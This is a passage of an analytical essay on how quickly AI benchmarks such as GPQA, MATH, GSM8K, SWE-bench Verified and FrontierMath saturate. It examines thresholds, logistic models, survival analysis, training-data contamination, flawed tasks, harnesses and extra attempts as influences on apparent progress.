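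A rough correction is to compare scores as shares of the highest attainable score on each test. A score of 90% on GSM8K is about 92% of the attainable 98%. The same share of GPQA's attainable 92% is about 85%, a score that first appears in Epoch's runs for a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from June 2025, 19 months after GPQA's publication. By this measure, the two tests lasted almost equally long. The exact number is unreliable because Krakauer had only eight points to fit for GPQA, and the same method gave an impossible ceiling of 104% for a programming test.

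The date also depends on who ran the test. OpenAI reported 73.3% on GPQA for o1-preview, an early version of o1 released in September 2024. Epoch got only 50% for the same model, and no model passed 70% in its runs until the full o1 in December. By Epoch's figures, models took 13 months, not ten, to pass GPQA's expert baseline.

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by 30 countries and several international bodies, gives another figure for GPQA. Its first edition, from January 2025, says scores rose from 33% to 70% in 15 months. Fifteen months before o1's result was June 2023, five months before GPQA was published, so the interval appears to start with the release of a version of GPT-4 rather than the release of the test. That is a reasonable way to describe progress between two models, but it isn't comparable with an interval measured from the test's publication.

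In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), who worked on the safety report, put the best GPQA scores at about 75% in December 2024 and 85% in October 2025. That is a rise of ten points in ten months, after 37 points in the previous 15. Smaller gains were to be expected with so little room left at the top of the test, so these figures alone don't show that progress slowed sharply.

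### How the threshold moves the date

MATH shows the effect of the threshold most clearly of the tests here, because the six students in its human baseline scored from 40% (the PhD student) to 90% (the olympiad medallist).

*ChatGLM* (2024), a paper on a rival family of models, lists scores for successive versions of GPT-4. Together with OpenAI's figures for o1, they give three quite different intervals for the same test:

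| Threshold on MATH | Model that had passed it | Time since publication |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, the PhD student | GPT-4 of March 2023, with 52.9% | at most 24 months |
| 70%, a student near the middle of the group | GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024, with 73.4% | at most 37 months |
| 90%, the olympiad medallist | o1 in September 2024, with 94.8% | at most 42 months |

AI took two years to master high-school competition mathematics if the PhD student's score is the threshold, and three and a half years if the medallist's is. Both figures are correct, so a writer could choose the first to show that AI mastered the subject quickly, or the second to show a dramatic speed-up by comparing it with GPQA's ten months. Each student answered only 20 problems, so one more or one fewer right answer would have moved a threshold by five points.

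The choice of threshold matters more when scores rise slowly. Krakauer found that scores rose by an average of 34 points a year on MATH, but only 9 points a year on MMLU. At those rates, raising the threshold by ten points delays the milestone by three or four months on MATH and by more than a year on MMLU. These averages are only a rough guide because they include models behind the frontier, but they match the table well. At 34 points a year, going from 40% to 90% would take about 18 months, the same as the gap between the first and last rows.

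MMLU shows how long the last few points can take. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, up from an earlier best of 75.2%. If expert level were set at 85%, that score would have reached the milestone after 30 months. The later GPT-4o scored 88.0%, still below the estimated expert score. Both versions of o1 passed that score in September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4.

### The Dynabench chart

A widely used chart in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem of mixed starting points by plotting results from several popular benchmarks on one scale. The first result on each benchmark counts as −1 and human performance as 0, so a line crosses zero when a system overtakes people. Kiela and colleagues concluded that overtaking people used to take decades but by then routinely took "just a few years".

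In 2023 Kiela and three colleagues updated the chart for Contextual AI, a company that builds AI products for businesses, and explained the calculation. The starting score is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. For any later score, they used:

position = (score − human score) ÷ |starting score − human score|

On MMLU, for example, the starting score is 44% and the human estimate is 89.8%, a gap of 45.8 points. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, which is 3.4 points below the human estimate. Its position is therefore −3.4 ÷ 45.8, or about −0.07, which means it had covered 93% of the gap.

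Because every line starts with a benchmark's own first results, the chart is better evidence for shorter intervals than a comparison between Aristo's project and GPQA's publication. It supports a large drop in intervals between the older benchmarks and those of around 2020. But the calculation still depends on which system benchmark makers tried first and which people they compared it with, and they made those choices for their own reasons. For OpenAI's GSM8K figures, the starting gap is only five points, which puts GPT-4's 92% at +6.4, far above anything it could reach on MMLU. Much of that difference comes from GSM8K's human baseline, which was the low score of a few children.

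Kiela and colleagues did not treat the zero line as proof of human-level ability either. Systems that had crossed it still failed on simple examples, so the team proposed Dynabench, a platform where people keep writing new questions to fool the latest models.

### Tests that do not fit a steady shortening

Some of the shortest intervals in the chart's history also came early, which fits poorly with the claim that progress has sped up. GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, was supposed to be "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods", the techniques of the time for reusing what a model had learned on other tasks. The best systems saturated it within a year. Its successor, SuperGLUE, was saturated even faster, according to Contextual AI. AI tests were therefore already lasting less than a year before GSM8K existed, several years before GPQA lasted ten months.

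The lines in the 2023 update then became slightly less steep. Contextual AI attributes this to the much harder tests that researchers made in response to GLUE and SuperGLUE, and to a change in how they tested models. Instead of training models on the task first, researchers gave them a few examples in the prompt or none at all. This makes scores harder to compare across those years, since a task is easier for a system that has trained on it. By 2023 the newer tests were approaching saturation too, though BIG-Bench Hard, a set of especially hard tasks, was still an exception.

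Scores on a single test also often move unevenly. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found several typical patterns. Results on ImageNet, a test of recognizing objects in photographs, improved steadily for years. Results on UCF101, a test of recognizing actions in videos, levelled off, while those on PROTEINS, a test about protein structures, stagnated and then suddenly jumped.

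GPQA looks like a milder case of the last pattern. *ChatGLM* lists scores of 35.7% for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 49.3% for the April 2024 version, a gain of about one point a month. Andrew White, a chemist at the research organization FutureHouse, said that observers had been disappointed by how little chatbots had improved at scientific tasks in the year and a half since GPT-4. Within a few months of the April version, o1 scored more than 25 points higher. An average over the whole period hides both the slow year and the jump, and an interval that happens to end with the jump looks short.

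The pace also varied by test for the same versions of GPT-4. Over those 13 months, scores rose by about 20 points on MATH, 14 on GPQA and 4 on GSM8K, but by less than half a point on MMLU. GPT-4 had little room to improve on the last two, since it started at 92% on GSM8K and 86% on MMLU.

Harder tests have brought scores back down, but scores on a newer test don't always rise faster in its first year than they did on an older one. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 25% in its first nine months, and on Humanity's Last Exam from about 5% to about 25%, while scores on GPQA rose nearly 40 points in its first ten. These figures are from 2025, and later models have scored higher.

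Lists of beaten benchmarks call for caution because older tests have had more time to be beaten. A test from 2025 can join such a list at the end of 2026 only if systems beat it quickly. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a survey of 60 benchmarks, found that older ones were on average closer to saturation. Benchmarks with more citations were also more saturated, but this link was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for age.

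## Why might benchmarks be used up faster even if progress were steady?

Even if AI improved by the same amount every year, it could use up some tests in four years and others in nine months. How long a test lasts depends on its questions as well as on the systems that take it, and designers have changed how they choose questions.

### The lifetime of a test under steady progress

In a simple model of a test, the score follows an S-shaped (*logistic*) curve as ability rises. At the bottom of the curve, a gain in ability adds few marks because almost every question is still too hard. The same gain adds many marks in the middle, and few again near the top, where hardly any marks are left.

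The calculation is easier with odds. A system that scores 90% gets nine questions right for each one it gets wrong. The *logit* of a score s is the natural logarithm of those odds, ln(s ÷ (1 − s)). It is about −2.2 for a score of 10%, zero for 50% and 2.2 for 90%. On a logistic curve, if ability rises at a constant rate, so does the logit. The time it takes to go from score s0 to score s1 is then:

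time = [logit(s1) − logit(s0)] ÷ (a × r)

Here r is the rate of progress, in units of ability per year, and a is the test's steepness, meaning how much the logit rises for each unit of ability.

Suppose a × r is 3 per year. Going from 10% to 90% raises the logit by 4.4, which takes about 18 months. If the best system already scores 40% when the test comes out, the logit has to rise by only 2.6, which takes about 10 months. Someone who saw only the two lifetimes might think progress had nearly doubled in speed. Doubling the test's steepness would halve both lifetimes, to about nine and five months.

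How steeply scores rise on a test depends largely on how much its questions differ in difficulty. For example, a system might start at zero, gain 10 points of ability a year and answer every question whose difficulty is no higher than its ability. On a test of ten questions with difficulties of 10, 20 and so on up to 100, it would take eight years to go from one right answer to nine. If the difficulties ran from 51 to 60 instead, it would score zero for five years and then go from one right answer to nine in under ten months. Scores on the second test would suggest a breakthrough, even though the system improved at the same pace throughout.

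Guessing raises the starting score. On a test with four options per question, a system that knows 10% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 32.5%. To score 90%, it has to know about 87% of the answers, and the formula, with a × r still at 3, gives 16 months to get there from 10%. Putting 32.5% straight into the formula gives only a year. Guessing therefore makes a test look much closer to saturation than it is, but shortens the time to reach 90% only a little. The early GPQA score of 33%, which *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) calls near-random, corresponds to knowing about 11% of the answers.

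### What the formula gives for real tests

The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate a × r from two scores and the time between them. The results for four familiar tests are surprisingly similar. The figures for MMLU and GPQA account for guessing.

| Test | Rise in the best score | Time | a × r, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (2020) | 44% to 90% | 48 months | 0.7 |
| MATH (2021) | 7% to 95% | 42 months | 1.6 |
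| GSM8K (2021) | 55% to 92% | 17 months | 1.6 |
| GPQA (2023) | 40% to 90% | 23 to 26 months | 1.5 to 1.7 |

MATH lasted more than twice as long as GSM8K, but according to the formula, the whole difference comes from MATH starting at 7% and GSM8K at 55%. MMLU is the exception. Its questions range from elementary to professional level, and a range that wide should make scores rise less steeply.

A fifth test gives about the same value of a × r. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) fitted a trend to scores from October 2024 to July 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for AI to fix. The odds of solving a problem grew about 5.8-fold per year, so a × r is about 1.8.

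These numbers are consistent with steady progress but don't prove it. Because a × r is a product, faster progress on a less steep test would give the same result. The logistic curve is also only an approximation. Krakauer fitted both a logistic curve and a straight line to frontier scores over time, using seven to ten data points per test. The logistic curve fitted much better for GPQA, the straight line fitted much better for MATH, and the two fitted about equally well for MMLU and GSM8K.

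### How designers choose the difficulty

The questions in the Regents exam and MMLU came from material written for people, so their difficulty for AI was largely accidental. Designers now often choose how hard a test will be for AI. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new test, and calls a test "already dead" if the top model starts at 80%. With a × r at 3, the top score rises from 80% to 90% in about three months, from 10% to 90% in 18 months, and from 0.1% to 90% in three years.

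Designers have good reason to want low starting scores. Wei writes in *Successful language model evals* that GLUE and SuperGLUE saturated so quickly that it was hard to show big gains on them, and people stopped using them. Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, goes further than El Filali and Bedar and suggests questions so hard that models would still score zero after improving threefold. shash42 objects in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that low scores at launch are the wrong goal, and that designers should think about every way someone could raise the score, because researchers will eventually find the easiest one.

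Very hard questions also do little to tell the best current systems apart, according to a mathematical model in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026). A question is most useful for this when its difficulty is close to the systems' ability. If it is much easier, they all get it right, and if it is much harder, they all get it wrong. Esposito and Zhang also assume that the cost of writing a question rises faster and faster with difficulty, since few experts can write the hardest ones. Designers therefore have a reason to aim just above what current systems can do. The resulting questions may be close together in difficulty, in which case scores would rise steeply as systems improved and the test would soon be used up.

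Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*. One of their tests asks about everyday life in Taiwan, such as the metro's rules on drinking water. They started with 2,665 questions and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven AI models got wrong. On those, the seven models scored between 46.9% and 74.6%. Within six weeks the best systems had scored above 74.6%, and one has since scored 91.6%. But six weeks is a poor measure of how fast the best systems improved, because all seven were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the strongest systems of the time might have scored higher from the start.

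### Tests that have not saturated yet

The bias in lists of saturated tests also affects average lifetimes. If the average includes only saturated tests, newer tests will tend to appear shorter-lived even if nothing has changed. By December 2026, a saturated test from January 2025 can have lasted at most 23 months, while one from January 2019 could have lasted more than seven years.

Suppose that designers published five tests in January 2019 and five in January 2025, and that both groups have the same true lifetimes.

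| True lifetime | Published January 2019 | Published January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | saturated at 12 months | saturated at 12 months |
| 18 months | saturated at 18 months | saturated at 18 months |
| 24 months | saturated at 24 months | unsaturated at 23 months |
| 36 months | saturated at 36 months | unsaturated at 23 months |
| 60 months | saturated at 60 months | unsaturated at 23 months |
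| Average of saturated tests | 30 months | 15 months |

The average lifetime seems to have halved. *Survival analysis* avoids this mistake by counting each test for as long as anyone has observed it. Medical researchers use these methods when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. In the 2025 group, one of five tests saturates at 12 months, leaving 80% unsaturated. At 18 months one of the remaining four saturates, which leaves three-quarters of 80%, or 60%. The evidence goes no further, and the 2019 group also had 60% unsaturated at 23 months, so the comparison correctly shows no change.

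The method can also use tests of different ages. For example, we can add to the newer group a sixth test, published in August 2025 and still unsaturated at 16 months. One of the six tests saturates at 12 months, so the estimated share still unsaturated falls to 83%. The sixth test is not counted at 18 months because it has not reached that age. One of the other four saturates then, and the estimate falls to 62.5%. This is higher than the estimate without the sixth test, and we didn't have to guess when that test will saturate.

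Survival analysis works only if the reasons tests drop out are unrelated to how long they would have lasted. Benchmarks often don't meet this condition, since researchers may abandon a test because scores have stopped rising or because nobody found it interesting. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, a study of 3,765 image and language benchmarks by Simon Ott and colleagues, found that only about half had results from three or more dates. Many of the others have no lifetime that survival analysis could use.

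### A snapshot of 60 benchmarks

Mubashara Akhtar, Anka Reuel and colleagues tried to measure saturation directly in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They studied 60 text-only benchmarks, most chosen because large AI developers used them in their reports. They define a benchmark as saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the test seems to allow.

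Their *saturation index* compares the best score, s1, with the fifth best, s5. It depends on whether the gap between them is large or small compared with the expected error, which they estimate from the scores and the number of questions, n:

error = √([s1(1 − s1) + s5(1 − s5)] ÷ √n)

R = (s1 − s5) ÷ error

index = exp(−R²)

An index close to 1 means the top five models are almost tied. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. The gap is 1 point and the error is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap was 11.4 points and the index was only 0.22. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks (48%) reached it.

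That 48% depends heavily on how the error is calculated. The usual formula divides by the number of questions, n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. This treats the 500 questions of MATH-500 as if there were only 22. With the usual formula, the index for MATH-500 drops from 0.92 to 0.14, which counts as low. The team found that the choice of formula made little difference to the ranking of the benchmarks, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five categories, so the ranking is more reliable than the 48%.

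The index also doesn't measure the second half of the definition, which is whether scores are near the top of the test. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, has an index of 0.99 although the best models score only about 79% on it. The team calls this stagnation. The conference slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* mention ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, as a case where a breakthrough can end stagnation.

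The study also looked at what makes a benchmark more likely to saturate:

- **Age.** High saturation was more common among benchmarks over five years old (54.5%) than among those up to two years old (42.9%). The trend in the average index was not statistically significant, though age was one of the two most consistent factors in a model that combined several.
- **Size.** Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, and size was the other consistent factor. Some of this follows from the formula, since more questions mean a smaller expected error and so a lower index for the same gap.
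- **Expert curation.** Benchmarks that experts had put together were less saturated than others of similar age. Some of them, including BIG-Bench Hard, had lasted for years.
- **Hidden test data.** Keeping the test questions or answers private made no clear difference. Only four of the 60 benchmarks did so, too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

The study can't show whether benchmark lifetimes are shrinking, because it assesses each benchmark only once. Researchers would have to compare tests from different years at the same age, for example the share of 2018's tests that had saturated within two years of release with the share of 2024's. When all tests are assessed at the same time, every two-year-old test comes from the same period, so researchers can't separate the effect of a test's age from the effect of its publication date.

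Developers tend to drop tests once their models do well on them, so the old tests that still appear in company reports may be unusually durable. This could explain why the share of saturated tests differs little between old and new benchmarks, even if lifetimes are not shrinking. If lifetimes were constant and developers kept every test, far more of the five-year-old tests than of the recent ones should have saturated.

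### Other counts of beaten tests

Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, used a simpler rule. They took 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had used and counted one as solved if any of the companies' models had scored at least 80%. They found that 27 were solved. Of the 25 unsolved benchmarks, 15 dated from 2025, eight from 2024 and only two from before 2023.

Deveci and Ataman take this as a sign of rapid saturation. Rapid saturation would produce the pattern, but so would a constant benchmark lifetime of two or three years, because the newest tests would not have had time to saturate. Their total of 52% is close to the 48% in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, but the two studies measure different things. Scores on a benchmark can pass 80% while the top models are still far apart, and the top models can also be close together below 80%, as on LiveBench.

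*From BERT to Frontier Agents* claims that benchmark turnover has accelerated, based on just three tests. It says that GLUE stayed useful for about two years and MMLU for about four, and that SWE-bench Verified is on course to last two. Even if these figures are right, the lifetimes get longer before they get shorter. Contextual AI had put GLUE's lifetime at under a year, so the first figure varies by source.

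Ott and colleagues also counted how often each pattern of progress occurred before chatbots became popular. Of 1,079 score histories up to mid-2021, 460 rose fairly steadily, 378 levelled off early, and 241 stayed flat for a long time and then jumped. The second group includes both tests that had reached their ceiling and tests that researchers had lost interest in. The jumps could come from real breakthroughs or from questions of similar difficulty, as in the example of the test with difficulties from 51 to 60, and the shape of the curve alone isn't enough to tell which. The team estimated that its data covered only about a third of all record-breaking results.

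Complaints that AI is outgrowing its tests date back to at least 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (April 2023) reported minimal progress over the previous year on most of the roughly 50 benchmarks in the AI Index, Stanford's yearly survey of the field. The best score on ImageNet had risen by only 0.1 percentage points. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) again said that evaluations "are being outpaced by the progress they were built to measure".

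### Hard tests that fall quickly anyway

The best argument against explaining this by steady progress is that designers have made tests much harder, and the tests still don't seem to last. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) credits GPQA with "remarkable staying power" but says that its recipe of text-only, easily graded questions that take experts at most several hours is now obsolete. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* says that most benchmarks last months and the best perhaps a year or two. That impression isn't based on a count, but it comes from people who build benchmarks.

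Under the formula, if a × r had been 1.6, as it was for MATH and GSM8K, scores on FrontierMath would have risen from 2% to about 6% in its first nine months, and scores on Humanity's Last Exam from 5% to about 15%. Both actually reached about 25%, which corresponds to an a × r of about 3.7 for FrontierMath and 2.5 for Humanity's Last Exam.

But those values come from the tests' first months, while the 1.6 covers nearly the whole life of a test. GPQA also started fast, at about 2.7 per year for its first ten months, and then slowed. Compared with that early rate, only FrontierMath stands out, and its value depends heavily on the starting score. If the best system had started at 4% instead of 2%, a × r would be 2.8.

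Low starting scores can also be misleading. A model as able as those used to filter the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, but not used in the filtering itself, would probably have scored higher than they did, and the difference would have looked like progress. Huang and colleagues checked their own test for this problem by choosing questions with six models and then testing a seventh on them. When the seventh was of middling ability, its score was within three points of the others' average, so the filtering had hardly distorted the scores. But they removed only questions that every model got right, a much milder filter than the one for Humanity's Last Exam.

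If a × r is higher on the newest tests, either the tests are steeper (a higher a) or AI is improving faster (a higher r). We can't tell which from a single test's scores, because they only let us estimate the product of a and r. To separate the two, we need results from systems that were run on both the older and newer tests, so that we can measure the same gain in ability on each.

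## How much of a rise in scores comes from the way the test is taken?

The difference between two scores on the same test measures a gain in ability only if nothing but the system changed, and other things often change too. A later system may have trained on the questions, or a tester may allow it 32 attempts at a problem that an earlier system tried once. Changes like these can move a score by ten points or more, which is more than the average yearly gain on MMLU.

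### Constant and growing bias

Suppose a system's true score rises by 10 points a year, but its published score is too high for some reason unrelated to ability. The effect on the apparent pace depends on how that error, or *bias*, changes over time.

| Year | True score | Bias of 5 every year | Bias grows by 2 a year | Bias grows by 1, then 2, then 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
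| 1 | 30 | 35 | 32 | 31 |
| 2 | 40 | 45 | 44 | 43 |
| 3 | 50 | 55 | 56 | 56 |

A constant bias of 5 points leaves the yearly gain at 10 points. If the bias grows by 2 points a year, the gain becomes 12 points, so progress looks faster but still steady. In the last column, the bias grows by more each year, so the gains are 11, 12 and 13 points and progress falsely appears to accelerate. Both growing biases lead to the same final score of 56. A bias can also appear all at once, for instance when a tester switches to better software, which makes a single year look like a breakthrough.

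The two milestones in the claim about school and PhD levels come from different tests. If a bias builds up in the same way over the life of every test, it shortens both intervals. Bias can explain why the PhD interval is shorter only if it was larger, or built up faster, on the later test.

### Questions in the training data

*Contamination* means that a system's training data included test questions or close copies of them. In the best-known check, in 2024, the company Scale AI had people write 1,205 new arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from AI. It called the set GSM1k and kept it private at first.

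The check works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. Scale AI told its writers how many steps each problem should take, so that the mix matched GSM8K's, and dropped some problems so that the answers were of similar size. It then showed people four old problems and one new one and asked them to pick out the new one. They were right 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. People working against the clock solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old. Two early language models that could not have trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

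A model that scores lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K has therefore probably memorized some of GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* found drops of up to 8%, mainly in smaller models such as Microsoft's Phi series. Models at or near the frontier scored about the same on both. Either their developers had cleaned the training data more carefully, or the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. The paper favors the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model showed no drop while its smaller ones did, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for only one model.

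The formula for steady progress converts the drop into time. At GSM8K's pace (an a × r of 1.6 per year), going from 84% to 92% takes about six months. So if GPT-4's 92% was as inflated as the worst scores in the study, the date for the GSM8K milestone is up to about six months too early. Since frontier models showed almost no drop, the correction is probably close to zero.

Later checks are less reassuring about famous tests. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American contest that leads to the national mathematics olympiad, and used contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20% higher on the 2024 paper than the contestants' results predicted, and one scored about 40% higher. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent contest.

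A chart of AIME 2024 scores would therefore overstate the gain between a model trained before the contest and one trained after it, because only the later model could have seen the questions. This bias appears early in a test's life, when the first models that could have seen its questions are released, and may stay roughly constant after that.

The newest evidence is mixed:

- Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used frontier models' scores on MATH-500 to predict their scores on AIME 2025. Models released after that contest did slightly better than predicted, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15, from 90 data points).
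- *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) tested models on Vietnamese school exams. They did no worse on the new 2026 papers than on those from 2025, beyond what chance could explain, after an adjustment for how pupils' own results had changed.
- *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that three models wrote better proofs for problems from before their training cutoff. But the effect was mixed or even reversed for some contests, and only a fifth of the problems were new to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the largest gap.
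- *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro guess missing parts of test questions. They succeeded much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated ones. This suggests that they remember some of the older questions, but not how many marks that memory is worth.

Deveci and Ataman write that it is "generally unknown" whether saturation comes mostly from ability or from contamination. For school arithmetic that seems too pessimistic, since the best models of 2024 did just as well on problems nobody had published.

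Contamination matters most for measuring the pace of progress if it differs between systems. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 public models on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. Rewording barely changed the ranking, and no model moved more than three places. Their method could detect contamination, because models deliberately trained on the test questions scored an average of 19 points higher on the original wording. The largest effect for a public model was 16 points, for Alibaba's Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, but the effect usually differed very little between models.

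If older and newer models are equally contaminated, the bias cancels out when we subtract one score from the other. But Xiao and Cheng tested models from around 2024 or earlier, so their result may not hold for today's frontier models. They also point out that newer models are both more capable and more exposed to old tests, so it is hard to separate the two effects by release date alone.

### Wrong answers and bad marking

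Contamination usually makes scores too high, while mistakes in a test usually make them too low. On a test where a third of the official answers are wrong, a system that can solve 30% of the other questions scores about 20%, one that can solve 90% scores about 60%, and a perfect system scores only about 67%. As scores approach this hidden ceiling, progress seems to slow down even if it hasn't.

In SWE-bench Verified, for example, a system solves one of 500 real software problems if its fix passes tests that it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected any fix that didn't use a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned.

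The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. If those tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, but in that case the odds of solving one of the remaining tasks would have risen from about 9 to 1 to about 30 to 1.

Contamination makes even that calculation doubtful. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the frontier's whole gain in six months. We therefore can't determine from the scores alone whether the gain reflects large improvements in programming or mostly better recall.

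OpenAI also used GPT-5 to probe three models for memorized solutions. All three, including models from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions in detail. If each generation of models has seen more of the tasks than the last, as OpenAI argues, scores become more inflated each time and progress looks faster than it is.

The Decoder noted that OpenAI might have a strategic reason to retire a test on which its competitors did well. The concern is fair, but the audit also exposed problems with OpenAI's own models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although Epoch AI had earlier called its error rate relatively low.

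OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. Scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The company estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Some systems scored much above 70%, which they couldn't have done if every broken task were impossible. One reason is that some errors make a task easier to pass. Human reviewers judged that the main problem with 9.4% of the benchmark was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. AI agents that reviewed it put the share at only 4.1%. Some of the rise to 80.3% may therefore come from incomplete fixes, although other faults made correct fixes fail.

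### Corrections that break a series

Fixing a test makes its future scores more accurate but harder to compare with earlier ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of problems and left 338 in the set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The reference site systems-analysis.ru lists 135 problems as corrected and 12 as removed, out of an original 350.

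For example, suppose a model had solved 100 of the 350 problems, a score of 28.6%. If Epoch removes 12 problems that the model got wrong, its score rises to 29.6%. If 30 of its answers that were marked wrong also turn out to be right, it has solved 130 of 338, or 38.5%. Its score has risen by about ten points even though the model hasn't changed. Someone who compared its old score with a newer model's score on the corrected test would count those ten points as progress.

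Scores on FrontierMath rose after its errors were corrected, while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch's posts collected in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Epoch also calculated corrected scores for a selection of older models, so those models can be compared fairly with new ones. Any trend that mixes the two versions contains a false jump in June 2026. The early rise from 2% to 25% was measured on the faulty version, so both numbers were probably too low.

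### The software around the model

A *harness* is the software that surrounds a model during a test. It supplies tools and instructions, and on long tasks it controls which earlier steps remain in the model's input.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra got two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. It scored 62.7% with the standard harness of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, and 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation reported both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

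Both scores are valid. Customers can use a model with its developer's software, so 99.9% may better describe what the whole system can do, but the foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. If an earlier model had been tested only with the standard harness, comparing its score with 99.9% would credit the new model with about 37 points that came from the software.

A harness that never changes may put some models at a disadvantage, but it doesn't create a trend, and a single upgrade raises scores only once. Epoch, for example, significantly upgraded its software for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so comparing its scores from before and after that month mixes the effects of better models and better software. If developers improved their harnesses faster every year and published only their best results, scores would accelerate even if the models improved steadily.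 That acceleration would be real for the models and harnesses together, but it wouldn't show that the models themselves were improving faster.

### Many attempts and bigger budgets

A tester can also raise a score by spending more on each question. If a system has a 5% chance of solving a problem, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^n

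For 32 attempts, this is 81%. But to get the full benefit, someone or something has to recognize the right answer among the wrong ones.

When Balunovic and colleagues tested models on the proofs of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and then judged them against each other in a knockout tournament to choose one. GPT-5 scored best, with 38%. A human grader who briefly looked through some of the unselected proofs estimated that scores would have been below 10% without the selection. That estimate is rough, but it suggests that the extra attempts about quadrupled the score. With this method, the 24 final answers that GPT-5 produced over four runs cost about $200.

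If testers had allowed GPT-5 32 attempts and an earlier model only one, much of the apparent progress would have come from the extra attempts. A testing budget that stays the same from model to model affects how high the scores are, but not how fast they appear to rise. Budgets that keep growing make scores appear to rise faster, and they exaggerate acceleration if they add more points each year than the year before.

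Differences in how a test is taken can also make progress look smaller than it was. OpenAI's first 55% on GSM8K depended on choosing from 100 solutions per problem, but GPT-4's 92% did not. Comparing the two scores therefore understates how much the models improved in the 17 months between them.

Progress can mean reaching the same score for less money. On four mathematics contests in 2025, Balunovic and colleagues found that xAI's Grok 4 averaged 90.4% for $7.56 per contest, while Grok 4 Fast averaged 90.6% for $0.18, about a fortieth of the price. A chart showing only the best scores would show almost no difference between the two models.

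*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, fixes the budget in advance. The test has 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, and an AI has to prove or disprove each one in a form that a computer can check. Five AIs each had a budget of $300 per problem, and one of them, GPT-6 Astra, solved two problems (3%). By late 2026, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 as solved, but that list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, at any cost. Epoch AI keeps its official runs separate, and these allow one attempt, $300 and 72 hours of working time per problem.

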